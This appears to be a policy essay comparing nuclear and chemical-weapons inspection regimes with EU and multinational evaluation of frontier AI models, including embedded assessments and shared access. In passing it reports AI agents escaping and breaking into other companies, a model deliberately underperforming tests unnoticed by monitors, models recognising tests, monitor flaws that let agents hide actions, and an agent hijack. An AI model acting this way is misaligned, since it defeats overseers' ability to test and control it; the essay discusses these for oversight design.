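The IAEA's Board decides questions of non-compliance by majority, and no member has a veto. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* quotes Iran's mission as complaining that the Board had again adopted a resolution "nonconsensually". If the Board had needed consensus, Russia alone could have blocked both the finding and the report.

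The report still took almost 15 months from the finding to the vote. Under the agency's statute the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but there is no deadline, and the Board put off this step three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The four Western governments described the delay as patience, meant to give Iran more chances to cooperate.

A binding Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, which is why AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic. But a referral can have consequences if the permanent members agree. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council demanded that Iran halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports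 Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

Those sanctions also show how states can get round a veto. The Council suspended them in 2015 as part of a nuclear deal with Iran, on condition that they would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, partly because Iran was keeping inspectors out, and the sanctions returned in September despite Russian and Chinese objections. Iran disputes that the sanctions are valid. They have increased the penalty for refusing inspections, but they haven't reopened the sites. The four Western governments were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November 2026, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026).

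### The challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and applies the same rules to all its members. States declare their weapons and the plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, and OPCW inspectors check these declarations on routine visits. Many of the plants belong to private companies.

For suspected cheating there is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, with the details in an annex on verification:

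1. The requesting state sends its evidence to the OPCW's director-general and to the Executive Council, on which 41 member states sit.
2. The director-general checks that the request is in order and informs the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team lands.
3. The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The two states concerned can't vote.
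4. The inspected state has to give the team access to the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. The team then has up to 84 hours there.
5. The team reports the facts it found and how much access and cooperation it received. The report goes to every member state.

Blocking an inspection takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. If both states concerned have seats on the Council, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them vote for it, abstain or stay away. An accused state needs far more votes to block an inspection than it would under an ordinary majority rule, though not the unanimity that the WTO requires to stop a panel.

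The inspected state can limit what the team sees. The annex on verification lists methods of managed access:

- taking sensitive papers out of offices
- covering displays and equipment
- logging off computers
- restricting chemical analysis to the presence or absence of banned substances and their traces
- letting inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
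- in exceptional cases, admitting only one inspector to a room

A state that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to settle the question another way. For example, if the team can't enter a hall containing a secret aircraft, the state might offer samples from the drains. The inspected state can also refuse an observer from the requesting state, but the final report must record the refusal.

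Another annex covers confidentiality. A state can mark information as confidential, and OPCW staff may see it only if their work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave, and a special commission settles disputes between states and the organisation about leaks. Inspectors must also leave out of their records anything they learn that is unrelated to the Convention.

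No state is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW trains for them and several governments have accused others of cheating. One reason is that the accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. Another is that the accused can respond with a request of its own. The Council can also make the accuser pay some of the costs if it finds the request abusive.

The most serious risk of requesting an inspection is that the inspectors find nothing and the accused state cites their report to other governments as evidence of compliance. Suppose a government is 70% sure that another state has a hidden weapons store, and an inspection would find the evidence half the time if the store exists. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still think there is a 54% chance that the store exists. Each year without an inspection request also makes the first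 request look more hostile.

States have looked for less drastic methods than the challenge inspection. A member can ask another for an explanation, which is due within ten days. After chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions, and in 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let its staff identify the attackers. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, and some defenders say the threat of one deters cheating. That is possible, but there could also be no requests if nobody took the threat seriously.

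### How American law changes the treaty

A treaty binds governments, so each member has to pass a law before inspectors can enter a private company's plant. The US Congress did this in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and added conditions of its own.

If a company doesn't consent to a routine inspection, the US government must get an administrative warrant from a judge. For a challenge inspection of a private plant, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The Convention permits this because it allows for constitutional rules on searches. But the judge needs evidence before the treaty's deadline expires, and the state that asked for the inspection may have only secret intelligence that it doesn't want to show to an American court.

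The act also allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security interests. The Convention contains no such exception: each member "shall permit" a challenge inspection, and members can't attach reservations to the treaty's articles. A president who refused one would comply with domestic law but breach the Convention. No member has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has needed this power to stop one.

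A further provision bars inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. The Convention lets inspectors send samples to approved laboratories outside the inspected country, so that its rivals don't have to trust its chemists. Under the American rule, rivals have to accept an analysis done on the site or elsewhere in the United States. Jonathan Tucker, an American expert on chemical weapons, warned that other countries would copy these exemptions and use them to obstruct inspections that the United States wanted.

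The act also lets companies claim compensation from the American government if inspectors cause them losses, for example by leaking trade secrets. This is a sensible way to encourage cooperation, because a plant manager has more reason to worry about a stolen formula than about the Convention.

Congress would probably attach similar conditions to an AI treaty. If it barred model weights and test records from leaving the United States, foreign evaluators would have to work there on machines that Americans control. If it let the president refuse a test on security grounds, the home state would still have a veto under national law, even if the treaty abolished it.

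### How far the comparison with AI holds

*International AI Institutions* cautions that people who model new AI bodies on organisations from decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed since. States now tend to extend existing bodies instead of creating new ones.

Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by comparing what is in a store with its records. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by that measure. Inspectors can't detect a copied AI model in the same way, because copying leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector can compute a digital fingerprint of the file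 to confirm that the tested model is the one on sale, but no visit to a data centre can show that there isn't another copy elsewhere.

The chips that run the models are more like uranium, because few factories make the best ones and the largest data centres are visible from space. A count of chips would show how much computing power a developer has, but not whether a model accesses a payroll server when its instructions forbid it.

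The methods of measurement also differ. Any competent laboratory measuring a uranium sample's enrichment should get nearly the same result, now or in ten years. The lists of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change until 2019. By contrast, AI institutes at first got different scores when they ran the same maths test on the same model, and tests of AI agents can be out of date within months.

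Managed access suits chemical inspections because the inspector's question has a short answer, and an instrument can detect a nerve agent without revealing what else the plant makes. An evaluator who wants to know the most an AI model can do needs time and the freedom to try different instructions, and managed access would restrict both. It would work well for only a few questions, such as whether a developer has switched its safeguards on and whether it tested a model before release.

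A chemical plant is in one place, but a developer may train a model in one country and run it on rented servers in several others, so evaluators need log-ins and records more than physical access. The OPCW is a better precedent than the IAEA because it regularly inspects private companies, and national laws require them to cooperate.

An AI inspection system would also have to cover different states from those the NPT covers. The NPT requires full inspection of the states that gave up nuclear weapons and exempts the five that hold most of them. An AI system built the same way would inspect countries such as Norway but exempt the United States and China. The chemical treaty at least applies the same rules to every member, but its strongest inspection power has never been used, and the United States has given its president a way to refuse inspections.

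National-security exclusions would do more harm in AI than in nuclear inspection. A state can usually separate a civilian power station from a weapons factory and exclude only the factory. But the same AI model may answer questions for a hospital and help an army plan its operations, so a clause excluding activities with "direct national security significance" could cover every frontier model in the country. Drafters could limit the exclusion to particular military uses and to versions of the model retrained for those uses, which would leave the version sold to the public open to testing.

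The most useful practice to copy from both agencies is how they report refusals. OPCW inspectors would have to report how much access they got, and the IAEA told its members which facts about Iran it could no longer verify. An AI evaluation body could likewise publish the date of each request, the access it asked for, the access it received and any reason for refusal. Both agencies can do this because states promised access beforehand, so a refusal counts as a breach, whereas a developer that turns evaluators away does not breach the Paris Declaration.

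A refusal must also carry a penalty, and it is safer for members to agree on that penalty in advance than to vote on it afterwards, when the developer's home state could veto it. For example, members could decide that their ministries won't buy a model until the body has tested it. Iran's case suggests that a penalty may not be enough, because Iran endured the sanctions and kept the inspectors out. A developer that sells to thirty governments might give in sooner, unless its home state orders it to refuse.

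## The European Union's power to evaluate AI models

Under the AI Act, which the governments of the EU's 27 member states and the European Parliament passed in 2024, the European Commission can demand access to a developer's model, test it, and fine the developer if it refuses. The AI Office, part of the Commission, which is the EU's executive, does this work. The power covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The member states agreed to the penalty in advance, and none of them can veto a test.

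### From an alert to a fine

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that roughly matches frontier AI. A model falls into it by presumption if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Enforcement can go through five steps:

| Step | What happens | What the developer must do |
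| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert (Article 90) | A scientific panel warns the AI Office about a model. | Nothing |
| Documents (Article 91) | The Commission asks for test records and other information. | Reply fully and truthfully by the deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Office or outside experts test the model. | Give the access that the Commission specifies |
| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission tells the developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. | Carry out the measure |
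| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission fines the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. | Pay, or challenge the fine in court |

The Act uses the word "request" for documents, access and measures alike, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores any of them.

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category (Springlex, *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, 2024). An alert needs at least a simple majority of the panel, which is 31 votes. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and it can also act without one.

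*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model in two situations. The Office can test a model to check whether the developer is complying with the law, but only if the developer's documents haven't settled the question. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, without asking for documents first.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out detailed rules in July 2026. Testers' access can go beyond an API to source code, model weights and everything that the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers did. Otherwise, the developer could learn the test questions and train its next model to answer them.

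An AI developer can send the Commission its objections to an outside expert who would test its model, but it can't refuse the expert, as a state can refuse an IAEA nuclear inspector. The Commission has to consider whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out, which is probably good because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a developer.

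Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Outside lawyers and technical experts acting for the developer can normally see the whole file. The developer can then challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The developer can also settle earlier by offering to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding.

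All this could take far longer than a developer needs to release a model, so in urgent cases the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, the Commission needs evidence that appears to show a breach of the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

### What the member states kept

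National governments kept the power to supervise most uses of AI. If a German company uses an American model to build a tool that sorts job applications, a German authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. The Office also supervises AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines.

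Member states also kept control of national security, so the AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a version that an army has adapted for its own use falls outside the Act, but the version on public sale can still be tested. The United States' national-security exclusion from nuclear inspections is much wider.

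National representatives vote on the Commission's detailed rules, including the July rules on evaluations. Approval requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a qualified majority normally takes at least four states, so Germany can't block one alone, even though it has almost a fifth of the population.

Governments don't vote on individual evaluations. The AI Office has to consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, but the Commission can go ahead even if the Board objects. The commissioners come from all 27 countries and may not take instructions from their governments. This makes the Commission fairly close to the trustee Majone had in mind.

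A reluctant government can still cause delay in several ways:

- **Consultation.** The Act sets no deadline for consulting the Board. It met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission could presumably consult it in writing, but some governments might insist on a discussion.
- **Money.** Governments and the European Parliament agree the EU's budget, which pays for the Office's staff.
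- **Courts.** Any member state can challenge a Commission decision, although the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Most EU countries have no frontier developer to protect, but the exceptions resisted regulation. In November 2023 France, home of Mistral AI, joined Germany and Italy in arguing that these developers should regulate themselves. The three countries have almost half of the EU's population, but they would have needed a fourth to block the law, and they eventually voted for it. The EU also had a common market, a court and a civil service long before the AI Act, while a new body of twenty states would have none of these.

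The Act leaves the power to publish more uncertain than the other six powers in an evaluation. The Office must tell the Board which enforcement steps it takes, but neither Article 92 nor the July rules require the Commission to publish what a test found. Norway or Barbados might therefore learn nothing from an EU test unless the Commission chose to share the results.

### Outside testers under the Code of Practice

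The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to have qualified outsiders test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests.

The chapter describes at least 20 working days for an evaluation as appropriate for most risks and methods. Where the test requires it, evaluators should get the model's raw outputs, data on its internal workings, the version with the fewest safeguards and the results of earlier tests. They should also have enough computing power to repeat their runs. After release, signatories should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with few safeguards.

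A developer can skip outside testing before release in two cases. The first is when the model is at least about as safe, for the risk in question, as one the developer has already assessed. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. It must then treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty. Because skilled evaluators are scarce, developers might rely on the second case quite often.

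Words like "adequate" and "appropriate" leave developers some discretion, as similar words do in the Paris Declaration. But in the EU, the AI Office can ask a developer to justify its choices and can run its own tests on the model if the answer is poor.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign at all. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it's less clear that it has to let external experts test its models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).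 However, the Act's articles require testing without mentioning external experts, and its preamble refers to internal or external testing. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

### The first four months

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model for cybersecurity work, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable legal power, had already tested Mythos.

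The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler represents developers before the Office and is more likely to have seen the letters. Some requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

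The letters' title, "Simple request for information", has caused some confusion. A company may ignore a simple request about certain AI systems, but Article 91 requires a developer to answer a request about its model.

In October the Office took up the summer's break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a press report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents but the Office had found them insufficient. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents but the Commission had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

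Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By early December 2026, no measure, fine or Article 92 evaluation had become public for any developer.

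The Commission could have tested a model for systemic risk straight away, and agents breaking into other companies seems a very strong reason to do so, although four months is a short time for a regulator and asking for documents first is normal. It may lack the means, or it may be wary of Washington. In July, after the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under another law, President Trump warned that it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

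### Models that never reach the European market

The break-ins happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission can't act on these cases. A Commission official disagrees in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

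The official's reading is easier to defend for a model that the developer also sells in Europe, because the developer then has a continuing duty to manage the model's risks. It looks strained for a model that nobody outside the company has used, because an escape, though harmful, isn't a sale.

If a company kept its best model to itself for a year and used it to build the next one, a court would have to decide whether the AI Office may test the unreleased model. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses but says that models with systemic risk should always remain subject to the relevant duties. The preamble does not settle the question because it guides judges without binding them.

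A developer can also release a model outside the EU first. A company with sales of €20 billion a year, a tenth of them in the EU, could be fined up to €600 million for refusing access and would lose €2 billion in sales every year by leaving the EU, so it has good reason to stay and grant access. But holding one new model back from the EU for three months would cost it at most €500 million in sales and would break no law. The delay only postpones the test, but attackers abroad could use the model in the meantime.

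### Who would run the tests

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) said an expansion of another 38 posts was already under way, but Soares reported that these posts were a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

The Office also needs a secure place to run dangerous models. In September the Commission was still working on its own secure test environments and was in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission can hire outside experts, but they need secure facilities too.

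Until the Office runs its own tests, it has to judge developers largely by their own work. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that companies still partly decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She wants them to disclose those choices in a common public format. That would make companies easier to compare, but it wouldn't reveal a danger they had all missed. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside developers' laboratories, where they could work on the developers' machines.

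## What access evaluators need and how several states can share it

What evaluators can find out depends on how much of the model and the company they may examine. An EU team working inside a developer's laboratory, as Hungary proposes, might still get only the chat window that every customer has. Up to early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could only send inputs and read outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that this was too little, and that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had.

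### Six levels of access

Casper and colleagues contrast black-box access with white-box access, which opens up the model's inner workings, and outside-the-box access, which covers the developer's data, code, documents and own test results. Developers and evaluators now bargain over smaller steps, so it helps to separate six:

| Access | What evaluators get | A question they can't answer with less |
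| --- | --- | --- |
| Public API | The product as customers use it, with all its filters | Will the product help an ordinary customer with a break-in? |
| Version without refusals | The model without filters or training to refuse | Is the model unable to do the break-in, or do the safeguards just stop it? |
| Probabilities and reasoning traces | The chance the model gave each possible next word, and the notes it writes for itself before acting | Did it enter the payroll server by mistake or on purpose? |
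| Fine-tuning | Permission to retrain the model on new examples | Could someone bring out a skill that the model doesn't show? |
| Weights and activations | The model's numbers, and the values it computes while working | Does the model contain a hidden trigger that no ordinary test would set off? |
| Training records and staff | Data, code, logs and the people who built the model | Did the training reward the bad behaviour? |

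Access to a model's output probabilities can save evaluators a lot of work. If a model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that reply is without waiting for it to appear. But this works only for a reply the evaluator has already thought of, and the same harmful advice can be worded in thousands of ways.

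Reasoning traces help even more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites a METR finding that monitors caught 80% of misbehaviour on average when they could read the traces and 52% when they couldn't. But the traces are useful only if models write down what they are doing. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when told to, could deliberately do badly in a test without alerting monitors designed to catch this. An evaluator who suspects this can retrain the model to bring out the hidden skill, but needs fine-tuning access to do so.

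Some of the six levels of access don't include everything the lower levels allow. For example, someone with only the training records can find out that the developer trained the model on the test questions, but can't run a test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit. It carries less risk than stronger access, works with any model design, and shows how the system behaves in practice. That last advantage is lost if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%, according to Charnock and colleagues. Black-box access is still enough to find out what a customer can get from a product. It would not have helped against the break-ins of summer 2026, because no customer could use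 the models involved in the way the developers did.

De facto white-box access is the most useful idea in Casper and colleagues' paper for a shared body. It lets evaluators run any program they like on the model without being able to copy its weights. Evaluators can use every technique that full white-box access allows, so ten states can examine the model thoroughly without needing ten copies of it.

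Developers have given outside evaluators somewhat more access since 2024. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces. OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints (versions saved during development) since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. The weights and the training process are harder to access from outside, which is the main argument for having evaluators work on site.

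### Working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work at the developer's offices with access close to that of an employee. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argued for this in detail in September 2026, mainly because evaluators can see more when nothing has to leave the premises. A remote evaluator needs log-ins that work over the internet, which thieves can also use, while an evaluator on site can use a company laptop in a locked room.

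Some dangers also depend on systems that a developer would struggle to reproduce for outsiders. In March 2026 METR sent one evaluator to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitors skipped it. METR called this problem "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitors also missed subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. Anthropic fixed that second flaw within 24 hours.

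Charnock and colleagues give three more reasons. Evaluators on site can follow up on surprises by asking the engineers, they can find weaknesses before these cause an incident, and they can investigate an incident sooner because the contracts and log-ins already exist. Developers and evaluators then have to settle seven questions:

| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
| --- | --- | --- |
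| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can reach, the model's alignment (whether it does what its developer intends) | At least these three |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When | At the developer's choice, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Special investigations after serious incidents, and a schedule where continuous work isn't possible yet |
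| On what terms | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | An agreement on all four before work starts |
| What to publish | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Whom to alert | Nobody, a senior employee, the board, or a government | The senior employee responsible for safety, then the board, and a government if both fail |

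Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay on site because developers change their models and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. American nuclear regulators similarly keep at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff for years may become too friendly with them to write a harsh report, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who work off site review the findings from time to time.

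They would let developers remove sensitive details from reports, but not findings that merely look bad. The evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether any removal affected their conclusions.

Their escalation plan would need to change before several states could use it. They don't say which government should receive an alarm, and a developer would presumably choose its home state's. Norway would then learn of a serious danger from an American developer's model only if Washington passed on the warning. A shared body would need a rule that alarms go to all members at the same time, and a home state may resist that rule more strongly than anything else in the scheme.

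### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised, and what exists

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to permanently hosting an outside team, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same month. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without the company editing them.

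In negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

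Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI firm owned by Accenture. In October the two companies were still working out what Faculty would be allowed to see and how it would report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already has a joint business with Accenture.

OpenAI got further. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations that would work inside it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

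| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of the monitors, still needs agreement |
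| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The model's inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI gives the assessors deep technical access, including source code, training data, unfinished models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their access to people is much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. It can publish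 what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though it may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. That is reasonable for a pilot, but Altman's promise remains unfulfilled, because a real employee can talk to colleagues without first requesting access to them. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This gap would probably bother governments most, because they have accepted voluntary safety rules from developers in place of laws.

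None of the four assessors is a government institute. Norway and Barbados will read the public reports like anyone else.

### Four ways to share access among ten states

Charnock and colleagues discuss one developer and its evaluators, and leave aside how several governments could share what the evaluators see. A developer that limits which employees Apollo may talk to won't give desks to ten national teams. The members of a shared body could divide the access in four ways:

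| | Risk of leaks | Cost | Speed | Trust in the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One member's institute tests for all | Low, because one team knows the secrets | One team | Quick once the developer agrees | Nine members have to believe the tenth |
| A joint team works on the premises | Low for weights, higher for what people remember | One larger team, plus vetting and travel | Slow to set up, quick afterwards | High, because members can send their own people |
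| Each member tests separately | High, with ten teams and ten sets of log-ins | Up to ten times as much | Slow for whoever is last in the queue | High for a member's own test, lower for comparisons |
| Tests run in a sealed computing environment | Very low if the hardware works as promised | High to build, low for each test | Quick for ready-made tests, slow for new ones | Depends on the chips and the software |

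METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shows that a single evaluator can keep the secrets of four rival developers and still write a public report about all of them. A single institute could serve ten governments in a similar way. Choosing that institute is difficult because the home state's institute will usually find it easiest to get access, but the other members have the most reason to doubt its results when a company from that state does well.

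Having another member repeat some of the institute's tests, chosen at random, would help catch softened results. If the institute tests for 20 dangers and softens five of the results, a member that repeats four tests has a 72% chance of repeating at least one of those five. The developer would have to admit a second team, but only for a few days.

Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI as a joint team to review its AI monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked the repairs, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in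 OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The two researchers came from non-profits that often work together. A team from ten countries would take longer to vet, and the home state could keep someone out by refusing a visa, much as Iran rejected experienced nuclear inspectors. Ten members could share three places and rotate them every few months. If the home state rejected a member's candidate, that member would keep the place. Otherwise the home state could keep rejecting people until a friendlier country's turn came.

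Developers would still fear leaks, because evaluators can remember what they have seen. The precautions under discussion in October included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. A ban like this would be expensive for a shared body, which would need a separate team for each developer.

**Separate tests.** OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both the American and the British institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the whole attack worked about half the time.

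A less persistent team might have stopped at the first conclusion, which is a good reason to have several teams. If three teams each have a 60% chance of finding a flaw, and they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is about 6%. But more teams also increase the risk of a leak. If each of ten teams has a 2% chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Repeating the work can also be expensive. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, the AI models they used to help read the evidence cost roughly $400,000, so ten governments doing the same work separately might have paid $4 million.

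**Sealed computing.** Some processors can encrypt everything in their memory so that not even the owner of the machine can read it. They can also produce a signed statement of exactly which program is running. A sealed test would go like this:

1. The developer and the evaluators agree on a program that will run the test, and on what may leave the machine.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model and the evaluators load the encrypted test.
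3. Both sides check the signed statement. If it names the agreed program, they release their keys.
4. The program runs the test and sends out only the agreed result, for example 31 successes in 50 runs.

The method hides the weights from the evaluators and the test questions from the developer. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried it with Anthropic and Britain's institute. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that anyone can download, in place of a secret one. The trial showed that the procedure works, but we can't learn much from it about the cost or speed of testing a frontier model this way.

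A limit on output protects the weights well but protects ideas badly. At one megabyte a day, extracting a two-terabyte model would take over 5,000 years, but a description of a valuable training method or a list of test questions fits easily into one megabyte.

Mistakes are also harder to find when nobody can look inside. Without the code and logs the teams exchanged, Singapore's institute might never have noticed its scoring error in the maths exercise. Members would also have to trust the company that makes the chips. Researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly broken this kind of protection, and the developer or its home state will often have that access.

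Combining three methods would probably work best. A small joint team could do the work that requires engineers and unfinished models. Sealed machines could run secret tests that every developer's models have to take, once someone has tried the tests openly on a model with published weights. After release, any member could repeat the simpler tests through the public API. But unless the law requires developers to admit evaluators, a developer can still keep them all out if its home state tells it to.

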